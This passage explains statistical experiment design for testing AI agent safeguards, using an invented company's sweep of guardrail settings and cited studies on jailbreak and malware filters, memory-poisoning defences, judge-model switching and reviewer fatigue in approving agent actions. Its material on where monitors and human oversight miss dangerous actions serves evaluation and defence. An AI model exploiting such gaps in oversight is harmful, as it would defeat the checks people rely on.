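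The date and the model version can bias the comparison too. The random run order in the company's plan makes it unlikely that an update to the model will be mistaken for the effect of a setting. *Blocking* reduces this risk further by dividing the sweep into periods and giving each period a balanced share of every configuration, so that a shift between periods affects both levels of each setting equally. NIST's *Randomized block designs* gives the usual advice, which is to block what can be blocked and randomize the rest.

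The company can spread its runs over ten days. Each day it takes nine tasks from each set and runs each task in its 16 configurations, in random order. That makes 288 runs a day, nine for each of the 32 configurations. Every comparison on a task then uses runs from the same day. If the developer announces an update, the company can pause and begin a new block.

An unannounced change of model is harder to catch. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had answered each call. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection of tasks and 32% in another, so comparing the two collections would partly have meant comparing the two models. Judgments can differ a great deal between model versions. In separate rounds of testing, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95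 of the 560 dangerous actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, though the conditions of the two rounds also differed.

The company should therefore log the model version on every call and decide in advance what to do if it changes. Yang had planned to use only the most common version for the main analysis, but dropped the rule because it would have discarded half of the dangerous actions. Treating the version as a block can also be wrong. Twelve of the 50 switches followed a refusal by the model. If refusals cause switches, a stricter safety setting could change which model handles the task, and correcting for the version would remove part of the setting's real effect.

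Before starting, the company should also check that all 32 combinations work. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences against poisoned agent memory, stacked four defences and found that one could no longer reach the memory store, which made it fail on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the fault before the reported runs. Without the crash, they could have mistaken the failure for a real interaction between the defences. They also gave every run its own storage. This matters at least as much for coding agents, since a file left behind by one run can change what the next one does. NIST's *How do you select and scale the process variables?* similarly recommends checking the design for impractical or impossible combinations.

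### Settings that are costly to change

To run the sweep in random order, the company must be able to change every setting between runs. Suppose that changing B, network access, means rebuilding the test environment at a cost of $20. Rebuilding it for each of the 2,880 runs would cost $57,600, compared with $200 in total for rebuilding it once a day.

Changing network access only once a day produces a *split-plot* design. The name comes from farming, where a whole field has to get the same irrigation method but each part of it can get a different fertiliser. Here the day corresponds to the field. The other four settings still vary within each day, so the company can estimate their effects, and their interactions with network access, as precisely as before. But it has to estimate the effect of network access itself by comparing ten days rather than 2,880 independent runs.

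The company can arrange the days in five pairs. Both days in a pair use the same 36 tasks, and each task runs in eight of its configurations on each day. One day has open network access, the other allows only approved sites, and a coin toss decides which comes first. If conditions shift the unsafe-action rate from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the estimated effect of network access is about 1.6 points. An analysis that treats all runs as independent would understate it as 0.9 points. Changing the setting only once, after five days, would be worse, because any trend over the ten days would look like an effect of network access.

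Jones and Nachtsheim, in *Split-Plot Designs*, show how the wrong analysis can mislead. In their example, engineers tested four coatings on steel bars at three furnace temperatures. Resetting the furnace took time, so they heated four bars together, one with each coating, and did this six times. Treating the 24 bars as independent gave a significant effect for temperature (p = 0.003) but not for coating (p = 0.386) or the interaction (p = 0.852). The correct analysis reversed all three conclusions, with p-values of 0.209 for temperature, 0.002 for coating and 0.024 for the interaction. The wrong analysis tested every effect against a single estimate of error, which mixed the large differences between furnace runs with the small differences between bars heated together. That estimate was too small for testing temperature and too large for testing coating.

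A setting that is hard to change can have very few independent trials. In an example from NIST's *How can I account for nested variation (restricted randomization)?*, an experiment on 16 copper strips changes the plating solution only after every four strips, so it has four independent trials of the solution's concentration. Plating 16 strips in each batch of solution instead of four would still give only four independent trials.

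### What one guardrail grid shows

A published grid of safety settings shows how much the factorial average can change a conclusion. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested a small chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with four optional safety texts and three filter modes. Two of the texts warn the model against jailbreaks and two against writing malware. Combining the 2⁴ possible selections of texts with the three filter modes gives 48 configurations, each tested on the same 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts. The appendix gives results for 47 of the 48.

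The main text reports that the "strict" filter reduced malware success from 0.48 to 0.38, or from 24 of 50 requests to 19. These figures compare only the two configurations without any safety text. The appendix allows the same comparison for every combination of safety texts that has a result under both filter modes.

| Comparison with no filter, malware requests | Matched pairs | Average fall | Standard error from the spread of the pairs | Standard error if all replies were independent |
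|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Strict" filter, no safety texts | 1 | 10 points | – | 9.9 points |
| "Strict" filter, all printed pairs | 15 | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | 2.6 points |
| "Mild" filter, all pairs | 16 | 6.4 points | 1.0 points | 2.5 points |

The reported 10-point fall is about one standard error from zero. Over all 15 pairs, the fall is 2.7 points, and eight pairs show no fall or a rise. The "mild" filter does better than the "strict" one. The filter is a classifier that estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful and replaces the reply with a refusal above a threshold. That threshold is 0.5 for "mild" and 0.8 for "strict", so the "mild" filter blocks more, which makes its better result less surprising.

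The standard errors calculated from the spread of the pairs are the smaller ones because all configurations answered the same requests, so the difficulty of the requests cancels out. But those standard errors apply only to these 50 requests. The appendix gives totals for each configuration, not results for each request, so readers can't use it to calculate how much the filters' effects would vary with a different set of requests.

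The grid can also be used to estimate the effect of each safety text. Across the 32 configurations with no filter or the "mild" filter, the two texts against malware each changed malware success by less than 1 point, with standard errors of about 1 point. One of the two texts against jailbreaks, which tells the model not to play an unsafe system, lowered malware success by 3.6 points. The effect of the other, which tells the model to reject attempts to bypass safety rules, seems to depend on the filter.

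| Average malware success | No filter | "Mild" filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction to reject bypass attempts | 47.3% | 43.8% |
| With the instruction | 52.5% | 43.3% |

The "mild" filter lowers success by 3.5 points without this instruction and by 9.3 points with it. The 5.8-point gap has a standard error of 1.4 points when estimated from the spread of the pairs, or 5.0 points if all replies are assumed to be independent. It is the largest of the four interactions between the "mild" filter and a safety text, so it needs a test on new requests before anyone relies on it.

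The choice of scale matters here too. The "mild" filter lowered jailbreak success from 98% to 90% on average. This reduction is only slightly larger than the one for malware in percentage points, but nearly seven times as large on the log-odds scale.

All of these figures depend on a weak measurement, because the same classifier filters the replies and judges them. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the filter and the scores share blind spots. The appendix suggests a more basic problem. The "mild" filter replaces every reply that the classifier rates at 0.5 or above, but the classifier still counts 43.5% of the final replies to malware requests as harmful. Abdulkadir does not state the cut-off for judging. If it is also 0.5, all of those "successful attacks" must be refusals that the filter inserted, which the classifier perhaps marks as harmful because it reads the malicious request along with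 the reply. The 6.4-point fall would then measure how often the classifier accepts the filter's refusals. With no filter, the classifier also flagged 39% of the replies to harmless prompts. People would have to read a sample of the replies to find out how much malware either filter stopped.

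## Testing many settings with few combinations

Each extra two-level setting doubles the number of combinations, so a full factorial needs 32 configurations for five settings and 1,024 for ten. A *fractional factorial* design runs only a chosen subset of them. The drawback is *aliasing*, which means the evaluator cannot tell some effects apart, however many times they run the chosen combinations.

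### Building a half fraction

A full factorial of four of the company's settings, A to D, has 16 configurations. An experimenter can halve that number by writing out the eight combinations of A, B and C, with − for the looser level and + for the stricter one, and setting D to the product of the three signs in each combination.

| A | B | C | D = ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − |
| + | − | − | + |
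| − | + | − | + |
| + | + | − | − |
| − | − | + | + |
| + | − | + | − |
| − | + | + | − |
| + | + | + | + |

The last column is also the column for the three-way interaction ABC, so the calculation for D's main effect gives D + ABC. (Interactions here are in Yates's halved form, which puts them on the same scale as main effects.) The other aliases can be found by multiplying both sides of D = ABC by D. A column multiplied by itself contains only plus signs, written I, so this gives I = ABCD. Multiplying that by CD gives CD = AB. The signs of A × B and C × D agree in every row, so the experiment can only measure the sum AB + CD. In the same way, AC is aliased with BD, and AD with BC.

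Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, grade such designs by *resolution*, the number of letters in the shortest product that equals I.

| Resolution | A main effect may be aliased with | A two-way interaction may be aliased with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | two-way interactions | main effects | 3 settings in 4 configurations, I = ABC |
| IV | three-way interactions | other two-way interactions | 4 settings in 8, I = ABCD |
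| V | four-way interactions | three-way interactions | 5 settings in 16, I = ABCDE |

If any one of the four settings has no effect, the eight configurations form a full factorial design in the other three.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test a coding agent that writes input files for GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids. The four settings were optional aids: a search tool for the documentation, a check that keeps the agent from finishing with an invalid file, the same check on demand, and a page of notes from earlier tasks. The agent attempted 17 tasks three times with each of the eight combinations, and its files were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched a reference.

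The search tool lowered the score by 0.037, while the other three main effects were at most 0.011 in either direction. The spread between repeats implies a standard error of about 0.009, so only the search tool's effect is distinguishable from noise. The cell averages also give estimates for the three aliased pairs of interactions, which are −0.010, +0.007 and +0.002. The first could come from the interaction between the search tool and the finishing check, or between the on-demand check and the notes, but it is too close to zero to need an explanation. A ninth combination, with everything except search, tested the main effects. They predicted a score of 0.923 and it scored 0.911, a difference within the noise.

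The screen used fairly easy tasks, on which the agent scored 0.910 without help. On ten harder tasks, the unaided agent scored 0.720 and the aided versions scored 0.768 to 0.789. Ho and colleagues did not test any combination that included the search tool on these harder tasks, so it is unknown whether search would have helped.

### Sixteen configurations for the company

For all five settings, the company can run the 16 configurations in which an even number of settings are stricter.

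| Settings at the stricter level | Configurations |
|---|---|
| None | the baseline |
| Two | AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE, DE |
| Four | ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE, BCDE |

The product of the five signs is − in every combination tested, so I = −ABCDE. Multiplying by A gives A = −BCDE, and multiplying by AB gives AB = −CDE. If interactions among three or more settings are negligible, this design separates all five main effects and ten two-way interactions.

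Repeating the configurations doesn't remove the aliasing. Sengupta ran a 16-configuration design of this kind twice. One contrast was +0.011 in the first run and +0.014 in the second, far above the noise, but it could come from either the interaction of two of the changes or the interaction of the other three.

The half fraction also doesn't make the estimates more precise. With 2,880 runs, each configuration gets 180 runs instead of 90, but every main effect still comes from comparing 1,440 runs with the other 1,440. The company has fewer configurations to build and check, but it never observes the ones with exactly one safeguard, which may be the most useful configurations that meet the limit.

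### Screening with even fewer combinations

*Plackett–Burman* designs test up to N − 1 settings in N configurations, where N is a multiple of four, so 11 settings fit in 12 configurations and 19 in 20. These designs have resolution III, so two-way interactions can bias the estimates of main effects. In the 12-configuration version, each interaction shifts the estimate for every setting outside the pair, up or down, by a third of the interaction's size. With 11 settings, one large interaction therefore distorts nine estimates slightly rather than one severely. The designs rely on *effect sparsity*, the assumption that only a few settings matter.

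*TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) screened 15 prompt components, such as "think through this step by step", for their effect on a small model's accuracy at school mathematics. Long prompts can confuse a model, so every prompt contained exactly three components. Each design used 21 of the 455 possible prompts and scored them on the same 200 problems. Because 21 prompts can contain at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs of components, at least 42 pairs were never tested, and the analysis had to assume that components don't interact.

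Xie and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing the 21 prompts, then tested each design's three best and three worst components on new problems. Harmful components were easy to find, and for eight of the nine designs the three worst lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points, largely because of instructions to set up equations and to draw a table. The three best components barely helped, with a largest gain of 1.8 points (standard error 1.6). Prompts chosen at random did as well as one of the best constructed designs.

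They attribute the weak gains to the model's high starting accuracy of 83%. The three-component rule is another likely reason. If every prompt has exactly three components, the results show how components compare with each other but not whether adding one helps, so the "best" may only be the least harmful. A good fit did not guarantee accurate predictions. The design with the best fit (R² = 0.95, the share of variance explained) was the one whose worst components did not lower accuracy as predicted. Fitting 15 coefficients to 21 prompts would give an average R² of about 0.70 even on pure noise.

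When settings have different numbers of levels, or some combinations are impossible, there may be no standard fractional design that fits. An algorithm can instead choose the configurations by searching for a *D-optimal* design. The evaluator first lists the effects to estimate, which defines a matrix X with one row per configuration and one column per effect. The algorithm then swaps configurations in and out until it finds no swap that increases the determinant of XᵀX. A larger determinant means less joint uncertainty about the listed effects. Effects missing from the list may still be aliased with those on it.

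Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, planned such a design for systems that search documents and answer questions from them. The systems have eight stages with two to five options each, which allows 30,720 configurations. An algorithm chose 242 of them to estimate 232 coefficients, so the design had only ten runs to spare. The team completed 167 of these. It dropped 63 that used GraphRAG, a method that builds a graph of the things mentioned in the documents, and the other 12 failed.

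Without GraphRAG the model still has 212 coefficients, too many to estimate from 167 configurations. The planned test of all 28 two-way interactions together was impossible on the data collected, as the paper acknowledges. The interactions can be estimated only one pair at a time, and each estimate can then absorb the effects of other pairs. One appendix states that all 28 remained estimable, which is true only in this sense.

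It was simpler and more informative to compare the sum of the separate gains with the gain from combining them. The three best separate improvements to the search results added up to a predicted gain of 47%, but the system that combined them gained 17%. For faithfulness, meaning whether the retrieved documents support the answer, the predicted gain was 28% and the best system reached 32%. The same system can therefore be close to additive on one outcome and far from it on another. The team had dropped GraphRAG because varying it alone didn't improve the search results, but their own findings give reason to doubt that kind of test. They also hadn't measured GraphRAG's effect on faithfulness.

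### When the ignored interactions are large

Box and Hunter expect high-order interactions to be small when the outcome changes smoothly with a numerical setting, or when the levels of a setting are broadly similar. They treat this as a working assumption to check as results arrive.

A full factorial can check the assumption that interactions are small. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five agent components on questions that require several facts. Main effects alone explained 91.6% of the variance between combinations. Adding the ten two-way interactions raised this to 93.7% but worsened predictions for combinations left out of the fit. These results support the assumption less strongly than they appear to, because most of the variance comes from one component, tools. The average score was 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without.

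Adding up the separate effects of settings predicted results less well for combinations that included tools. In the first set of runs, adding reasoning instructions to tools lowered the score by 0.067, and adding self-review lowered it by 0.072. Adding both lowered it by only 0.013, which is 0.126 less than the sum of the two separate drops. Liu reports this as a three-way synergy but calls the finding exploratory. Over ten repeats the gap falls to 0.045, so much of the original gap was probably due to chance.

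For safeguards, whether the assumption holds depends on how well they work. Suppose each of the five settings, at its stricter level, lets through a share r of the unsafe actions that reach it, independently of the others. With k settings at the stricter level, the unsafe-action rate is 8% × rᵏ. Multiplying out the coded columns shows that, in percentage points, each order of interaction is (1 − r)/(1 + r) times the size of the order below. If every safeguard stops half of the unsafe actions, the ratio is a third and a four-way interaction is only 4% of a main effect. If every safeguard stops 90%, the ratio is 0.82 and a four-way interaction is 55% of a main effect. The company's half fraction would then overstate every main effect by 55%, and the other half fraction would understate it by as much. Analysing the results in log-odds avoids most of this error, because safeguards whose effects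 multiply hardly interact on that scale, but it requires enough unsafe runs in each configuration.

Changing the scale doesn't help when safeguards back each other up. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, give an example from genetics, where one gene can compensate for the loss of a similar one, so the cell is disrupted only when both are disabled. Suppose that tightening any one of A, B and D is enough to hold the unsafe-action rate at 2%, that the rate is 8% when all three are loose, and that C and E have no effect. In the company's 16 configurations, A, B and D are all loose only when C and E are at the same level, so the analysis would wrongly report a 1.5-point interaction between C and E.

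### How a fraction can drop the wrong safeguard

Aliasing is a bigger problem at resolution III. Suppose the company tests only the escalation threshold (A), network access (B) and the checking model (D), in four configurations with D = AB. A and B prevent the same unsafe actions, so either one lowers the rate from 8% to 5%, and using both lowers it no further. The checking model lowers the rate by another 1.5 percentage points in every case. The table shows the true rates, and the four configurations the company tests are in bold.

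| A | B | Checking model off (invented) | Checking model on (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | 8% | **6.5%** |
| + | − | **5%** | 3.5% |
| − | + | **5%** | 3.5% |
| + | + | 5% | **3.5%** |

The two bold rates with the checking model average 5%, and so do the two without it, so the company concludes that the checking model contributes nothing. Although the company sees that only the configuration with all three safeguards meets its 4% limit, it removes the checking model to save money, and the unsafe-action rate rises to 5%.

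The estimate for D is the sum D + AB, which is −1.5 + 1.5 = 0. More runs of the same combinations would only make the company more confident in this wrong estimate. The error is likely when safeguards overlap, because their interaction is positive while a useful safeguard's main effect is negative, so the two cancel. If the company had set D = −AB, the checking model would appear twice as effective as it is.

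An evaluator can also create this problem needlessly by using D = AB to test four settings in eight configurations. That design has resolution III, but D = ABC would give resolution IV with no extra configurations. Minitab's *What is a design generator?* describes a statistics program that defaults to the highest available resolution.

The remedy is a *fold-over*, a second set of configurations with every sign reversed. Here it consists of the four configurations the company skipped, where the average is 3.5% with the checking model and 6.5% without it. This half estimates D − AB as −3. The average of the two estimates, 0 and −3, is D's true effect of −1.5, and half their difference is the interaction, +1.5. A shift in the overall rate between the two stages doesn't bias either result, because each estimate compares configurations within one stage.

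Reversing every sign in the eight-configuration design with I = ABCD produces the same eight configurations, because four reversals leave the product unchanged. Reversing a single column gives the missing half. Box and Hunter work through such a case with real-valued data. In their first half, AB + CD was −1.6, which an experimenter might have attributed to AB. In the second half, AB − CD was +0.8, so AB was only −0.4 and CD was −1.2.

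Follow-up runs can separate aliased effects, but the estimates will still be noisy. Even if the company spread 2,880 runs over all eight configurations in the invented table, it would have only about a 45% chance of detecting the checking model's 1.5-point effect. Comparing only the two configurations in the bottom row would address the decision directly, but 80% power would take about 2,830 runs of each. The company's plan already includes a protection that takes fewer runs, a final test of the exact configuration to be deployed. A configuration with a true rate of 5% would almost certainly fail that test.

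*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) applies a sequence of this kind to five settings in the training of small language models. The study first ran each of 16 configurations once and later repeated the screen with five random seeds. In a separate experiment with the most influential setting held fixed, interactions among the others were smaller than the main effects. In the first screen, after two minutes of training, one setting appeared to increase the model's error by 0.045. With five seeds and five minutes of training, the estimate was 0.005, with an interval from −0.009 to 0.020. Chavarro Polania concludes that the early result did not replicate, but every other effect also shrank with longer training, so the training time may explain part of the drop.

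### When a full factorial is worth its cost

The invented company should run all 32 configurations. Its costs depend on the total number of runs, so 90 runs in each of 32 configurations cost the same as 180 in each of 16. Both designs give equally precise estimates of main effects and two-way interactions, but the full factorial has no aliasing. It also tests every configuration the company might choose, which matters when safeguards may back each other up.

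A half fraction is more worthwhile when each configuration is expensive to prepare. If building and checking one took $500 of an engineer's time, the half fraction would save $8,000, enough for about 1,670 more runs at $4.80 each. Fractional designs also become more useful as the number of settings grows. Ten settings fit into 32 configurations at resolution IV, and the company could then run a full factorial on the three or four that seem to matter, including any whose estimates might hide an interaction.

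If software can switch every setting automatically, the company doesn't need a fixed list of combinations. Shyamal and colleagues analyse designs that assign each setting at random in every run. They prove that giving each level a probability of one half is close to optimal for estimating interactions up to any chosen order. With ten settings and 2,880 runs, each combination would occur about three times. That is far too few to judge any one combination, but the full set of runs is enough to estimate main effects and two-way interactions.

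## Response surfaces and the test for a best intermediate setting

The two-level designs described so far can show that a setting matters, but not that a value between the two levels works better than both. How often an agent asks for human approval is one setting where a middle value might be best. An agent that rarely asks will take some dangerous actions without review, while one that asks constantly may lead reviewers to approve requests without reading them.

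Suppose the invented company runs a separate experiment in which it gives each of the agent's actions a risk score and sends the riskiest 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% to an employee. The share sent is the *escalation rate*. Employees answer these requests in place of the stand-in program from the company's plan.

| Escalation rate (invented) | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-action rate | 12% | 8% | 7% | 8% | 11% |

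If the company tested only the two end settings, it would find 12% and 11% and conclude that escalation hardly matters. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the company cannot tell from two levels whether the response curves between them.

With several numerical settings, an evaluator can add a *centre point*, a configuration with every setting halfway between its low and high levels. If the centre point's unsafe-action rate differs from the average of the other configurations, the surface is curved. NIST's *Response surface designs* explains that this comparison detects curvature but can't show which setting causes it. Every setting is in the middle at once, so their curvatures are aliased.

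### Fitting a curve

A *response surface* is a fitted function that predicts the outcome from the settings. The simplest one with a peak or a trough is the quadratic

rate = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x².

Here x runs from −2 to 2, and each step is 20 percentage points of escalation. A positive β₂ gives a trough and a negative one gives a peak. The slope of the curve is β₁ + 2β₂x, which is zero at the *stationary point*, x = −β₁/(2β₂). For the table, least squares gives

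rate = 6.91 − 0.20x + 1.14x²,

so the stationary point is 0.20/(2 × 1.14) ≈ 0.09 steps above the middle. That corresponds to an escalation rate of 52% and a predicted unsafe-action rate of 6.9%.

As in the factorial sweep, a log-odds form rules out impossible rates:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x².

It also puts the trough at 52% here. A curve with a trough in the rate also has one in the log-odds, because the log-odds rise whenever the rate rises, but whether two settings interact can depend on the scale.

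For several settings, the quadratic also includes their two-way interactions. *Response Surfaces*, a set of course notes, writes it as

rate = β₀ + βᵀx + xᵀBx.

The vector β holds the slopes. The diagonal entries of the matrix B are the coefficients of the squared terms, and each off-diagonal entry is half the corresponding interaction coefficient. The stationary point is −½B⁻¹β. It is a minimum if all the eigenvalues of B are positive and a maximum if all are negative. If the signs are mixed, it is a *saddle*, a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others.

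An evaluator who varies one setting at a time can mistake a saddle for a minimum. Suppose the rate, in percent, is 7 + x₁² + x₂² + 3x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two settings. Moving either setting alone away from zero raises the rate, so 7% looks like the minimum. But the eigenvalues, 2.5 and −0.5, have opposite signs, so the point is a saddle. Raising one setting and lowering the other by one step each reduces the rate to 6%.

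Squared terms only make sense for settings with meaningful intermediate values. *Optimization of Actuarial Neural Networks with Response Surface Methodology* (Ariuntugs and Maduranga, 2024) used the method to tune a neural network that predicts insurance claims. Dropping two of the tuned quantities after the first stage cut the number of runs from 288 to 188 with almost no loss of accuracy. However, one of the quantities was the training algorithm, numbered from 0 to 6. The order is arbitrary, so a curve fitted through the numbers is meaningless. Squared terms would also be meaningless for the company's safety instructions, which are either present or absent.

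### The central composite design

Testing three settings at three levels each takes 27 configurations, although the quadratic has only ten coefficients. A *central composite design* needs fewer. For three settings, NIST lists 20 trials:

- 8 corners, which form the usual two-level factorial
- 6 star points, each with one setting moved up or down from the centre and the other two in the middle
- 6 repeats of the centre point.

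That makes 15 different configurations. The company could use them to vary the escalation rate, the step limit and the score at which the checking model blocks an action. If it divided 2,880 runs evenly among the 20 trials, each trial would get 144 runs and the centre configuration would get 864.

The star points usually lie 8^(1/4) ≈ 1.68 times as far from the centre as the corner levels of the same setting. At this distance, the precision of a prediction depends only on how far it is from the centre. With corners at escalation rates of 30% and 70%, the star points are at 16% and 84%. If a setting can't go beyond its corner levels, the star points can be placed at those levels instead, but this makes the estimates of the squared terms less precise. The *Box–Behnken* design takes 15 trials for three settings and has no corner points, which helps when combining several extremes is impractical.

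The method goes back to a 1951 paper by the statistician George Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson. Box (1999), in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*, recalls that when he joined the chemical company ICI in 1948, his colleagues met the idea of designed experiments with derision. They had already tried enormous factorials planned in advance, and had given up after a few runs because the early results showed that they were testing the wrong temperatures and pressures. Box and Wilson therefore worked in stages. Experimenters start with a small two-level design, move the settings in the direction that improves the outcome, and add star and centre points once the slope levels off. (Bayesian optimisation, which a later section covers, also uses earlier results to choose the next trials.)

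In an example from *Response Surfaces*, chemists first measured the yield of a reaction at two times and two temperatures, plus three trials at the centre. Neither slope was significant, but yields averaged 84.1 at the centre and 81.9 at the corners, clear evidence of a bend. The chemists then added star points and more centre trials, and the fitted surface had a maximum inside the tested range. Yields in this second batch were about 4.5 lower throughout, about twice the difference between centre and corners. Because both batches included centre trials, the analysis could remove this shift. A company that adds star points weeks after its factorial also needs centre trials in both batches, in case the agent's model has changed.

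Box compares this kind of exploration to detective work and a formal test to the trial that follows. He argues that fixed significance levels make little sense during the detective work. An evaluator can explore a response surface without them if the chosen configuration later has to pass a test on held-out tasks. But the claim that a middle setting is safer than both extremes needs its own formal test.

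### How many runs it takes to detect a bend

Results from agents are much noisier than those from the chemists' reaction. The chemists' repeated trials at the centre varied by about 0.2, a tenth of the size of the bend. With 100 runs at each escalation rate, the company's unsafe-action rates have standard errors of 2.6 to 3.2 points, and the rate at the centre is only 4.5 points below the average of the two ends.

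For five equally spaced levels with the same number of runs, the least-squares estimate of the squared term is

β₂ = (2 × 12 − 8 − 2 × 7 − 8 + 2 × 11)/14 = 16/14 = 1.14.

The numerator, 16 points, has a standard error of

√((4 × 0.1056 + 0.0736 + 4 × 0.0651 + 0.0736 + 4 × 0.0979)/100) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points. The bend is therefore about 1.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.15), so 500 runs don't establish that a middle value is best, however neat the table looks. With 400 runs per level and the same rates, the bend is about 2.9 standard errors from zero (p = 0.004). If these are the true rates, 80% power takes about 370 runs per level, or 1,870 in total. That is nearly two thirds of the runs left after the pilot, for one setting.

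Using only three levels would help a little. If the company split 500 runs among escalation rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, the bend would be 1.7 standard errors from zero. But a quadratic passes exactly through any three points, so the company couldn't check whether a quadratic is the right shape.

### Why a significant squared term is not enough

Suppose instead that the five unsafe-action rates were 14%, 9%, 7%, 6% and 6%, with 400 runs each. More escalation lowers the unsafe-action rate at first and then makes no difference. The squared term is significant (p = 0.04), and the fitted curve has its lowest point at an escalation rate of 74%, inside the tested range. By the usual standard, the company would conclude that an intermediate setting is best, even though the observed unsafe-action rate never rises.

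Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, show why this standard is too weak. A trough requires the curve to slope down at the low end of the range and up at the high end. They apply a one-sided test to each slope and accept a trough only if both are significant. In the example, the slope at the high end is 1.2 points per step with a standard error of 1.5 (p = 0.20), so the company has no evidence that the rate rises again. The original sweep fails this test with 500 runs (p = 0.08 and 0.09) but passes with 2,000 (both p < 0.005).

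Lind and Mehlum found seven articles in the *American Economic Review* since 2001 that used regression to identify such a shape, and none used this test. They also reanalysed data on whether inequality rises and then falls as countries grow richer. The squared term was 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the downward slope at the high end was 1.85 standard errors from zero. The hump was still significant, but the evidence for it was weaker than the usual method suggested.

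Their test has its own weakness because it assumes that the true curve is quadratic. If the company ran the second example with 1,600 runs per level and saw the same five rates, the p-value for the upward slope would fall just below 0.05. The test would then indicate a trough even though the rates never rise. More runs make this error more likely because they reduce the noise without correcting the shape of the fitted curve.

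Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, explains how such errors arise, using a study of AI use and creativity at work. Employees rated how much they used AI on a scale from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity. A quadratic fitted to these ratings suggested that creativity peaked at moderate use. But 38% of the employees had scores between 1 and 2, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% scored above 6. A quadratic can't level off and stay level, so after fitting the steep rise it had to turn down. When Simonsohn removed the employees with the lowest scores, the downturn at the high end disappeared.

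*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) instead proposes fitting one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. The test finds a trough only if the low line slopes significantly downward and the high line slopes significantly upward. In the creativity study, this test found no significant peak (p = 0.81). The procedure uses the data to choose a breakpoint that strengthens the weaker line. It also uses standard errors that allow for unequal noise, because a reader found a case where the original version gave about 20% false positives. Unsafe-action rates need that correction because their noise changes with the rate.

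In a simple version of the test, the company fixes the breakpoint at 50% in advance and includes that level in both lines. The slope of a line fitted to three equally spaced levels depends only on the outer two, so the test compares the middle rate with the rate at each end. With 2,000 runs, the original sweep just passes, since the slopes are 2.4 and 2.0 standard errors from zero. With 500 runs, they are 1.2 and 1.0, so it fails. The second example fails with any number of runs because its upper line slopes down. The company should use the two lines to decide whether there is a trough, and the quadratic only to describe it.

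### Where the lowest point lies

An estimated optimum of 52% needs a confidence interval. Lind and Mehlum use E. C. Fieller's method, which keeps every value of x at which the fitted slope is not significantly different from zero. With 2,000 runs, the 90% interval for the safest escalation rate is 44% to 61%. With 500 runs, the interval includes every escalation rate, because the slope isn't significantly different from zero anywhere on the curve. In the inequality data, the upper end of the interval for the turning point was an income more than eight times as high as the lower end.

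The company cares about how much the unsafe-action rate changes, which the interval from 44% to 61% does not measure. According to the fitted quadratic, every escalation rate from 33% to 70% gives an unsafe-action rate within 1 percentage point of the minimum. Distinguishing an unsafe-action rate of 7% from one of 8% with 80% power would take about 10,900 runs at each level.

The company should therefore report that the unsafe-action rate is roughly flat between escalation rates of 33% and 70%, and higher on either side. A flat region is also more useful than a single optimum because the company can choose a setting within it on other grounds, such as the number of approvals needed, which is less than half as many at 33% as at 70%. Box likewise notes that experimenters can use a ridge, a line along which the outcome barely changes, to find a cheaper process. The predicted minimum of 6.9%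 may be too low, as the section on overrated settings explains.

### Why a middle setting might be safest

A bend in one noisy sweep is more believable if there is a known mechanism behind it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the most obvious one, reviewer fatigue. A model scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ earlier requests was

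r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests. Its catch rate then falls by 2 percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%.

| Reviewer capacity C | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Dangerous actions missed when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
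| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two thirds of them. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the trough follows from that assumption. Confirming the trough would take a study of real reviewers.

The optimum also depends on the mix of actions. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions (66%) should not have run without approval. A perfect scorer would therefore have escalated those 83, a rate close to the simulated optimum. In ordinary work, where dangerous actions are much rarer, the safest escalation rate could be far lower.

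Anthropic's August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers, described earlier, provides some evidence about real people. The testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands overall. This rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the block rate of Claude Code's classifier did not change.

This supports Turan's assumption that catch rates fall as requests accumulate, but the rates themselves are very different. Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything at first and still catches half of the dangerous actions after 50 requests. Even when the real testers were fresh, they missed most of the commands. This may be partly because they worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

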